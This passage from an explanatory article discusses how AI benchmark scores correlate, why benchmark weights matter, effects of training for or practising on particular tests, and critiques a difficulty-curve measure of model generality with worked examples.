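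If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 still put about 23% of pairs of models in opposite orders. For those pairs, the weights determine which model ranks higher. Epoch also warns that a wide range of release dates inflates the correlations. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019, but people choosing a model usually compare recent ones.

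Some models are better at some kinds of task than others. The "Claudiness" in the title is a second, weaker pattern in the scores, in which Anthropic's models tended to be good at working as agents but worse at vision and mathematics. The differences can be larger on narrow jobs. *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026) compared 17 models that run on a desktop computer. The best model at checking compliance with guidelines came fifth at finding the points peer reviewers had raised, and got none of four journal abbreviations right. Each of these tests was small, but an editor could reasonably use different models for different jobs.

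The correlation may also fail for new kinds of tasks, depending on why it exists. If all the scores reflect one underlying ability, a new benchmark should follow the same pattern. But if developers are working on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all, a task nobody has trained for could break the pattern. Epoch's article takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the second explanation. Statistical studies disagree on the number of abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one that found three and another that found only one.

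Training models for an index's benchmarks can also weaken the link between the index and other abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks for which leading developers had published results with benchmarks for which they hadn't. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group. That is about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The comparison dates from 2025, and developers have more reason to train for an index's benchmarks once the index becomes a target.

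Preparation for a particular test can also make benchmark rankings differ more than the underlying abilities do. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gave every model the same practice before testing it. Two sets of mathematics problems ranked the models quite differently before the practice and much more similarly afterward. Some disagreements about weights may therefore disappear if evaluators give all the models equal preparation.

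### Measuring generality by the shape of a curve

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose looking beyond the average. They point out that two systems can have the same average when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. Following earlier work by Hernández-Orallo and others, they plot a model's success at each level of difficulty, which gives its agent characteristic curve:

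ψ(h) = average result on tasks of difficulty h

They want a general model to succeed reliably up to some level and then fail, rather than having scattered successes. They define generality as 1/S, where S is the spread of the curve:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² · ψ(h) dh

and h̄ is the average difficulty, weighted by success.

As written, this formula penalises ability. A model that solves everything up to level 4 and nothing beyond has a spread of 2.3 and a generality of 0.43, while one that solves everything up to level 8 has a spread of 6.5 and a generality of 0.15. Measuring the spread of the levels at which success drops would fit the aim better. Both models would then have a spread of zero, because each model's success drops at a single level.

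Dhar and colleagues say that organising tasks by difficulty keeps their measures stable when the task distribution shifts. This is true for shifts between easy and hard tasks, but someone still has to weight the tasks within each level, as with the other measures based on difficulty.

Suppose a model can solve coding tasks up to level 5 but legal tasks only up to level 1. If half the tasks at every level are coding, its success rate falls from 100% to 50% at level 1 and to zero at level 5, and its generality, calculated with the corrected spread, is 0.5. An evaluator can raise that score by changing only the mix of subjects within each level. If 80% of the tasks are coding, the model's generality rises to 0.625. If they all are, its spread is zero and it counts as perfectly general.

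The curve is still useful because it shows where a model fails, which a single average does not. An evaluator can also draw a separate curve for each subject, which would reveal this model's weakness in law whatever the mix. Combining those curves into one measure of generality would again require weights.
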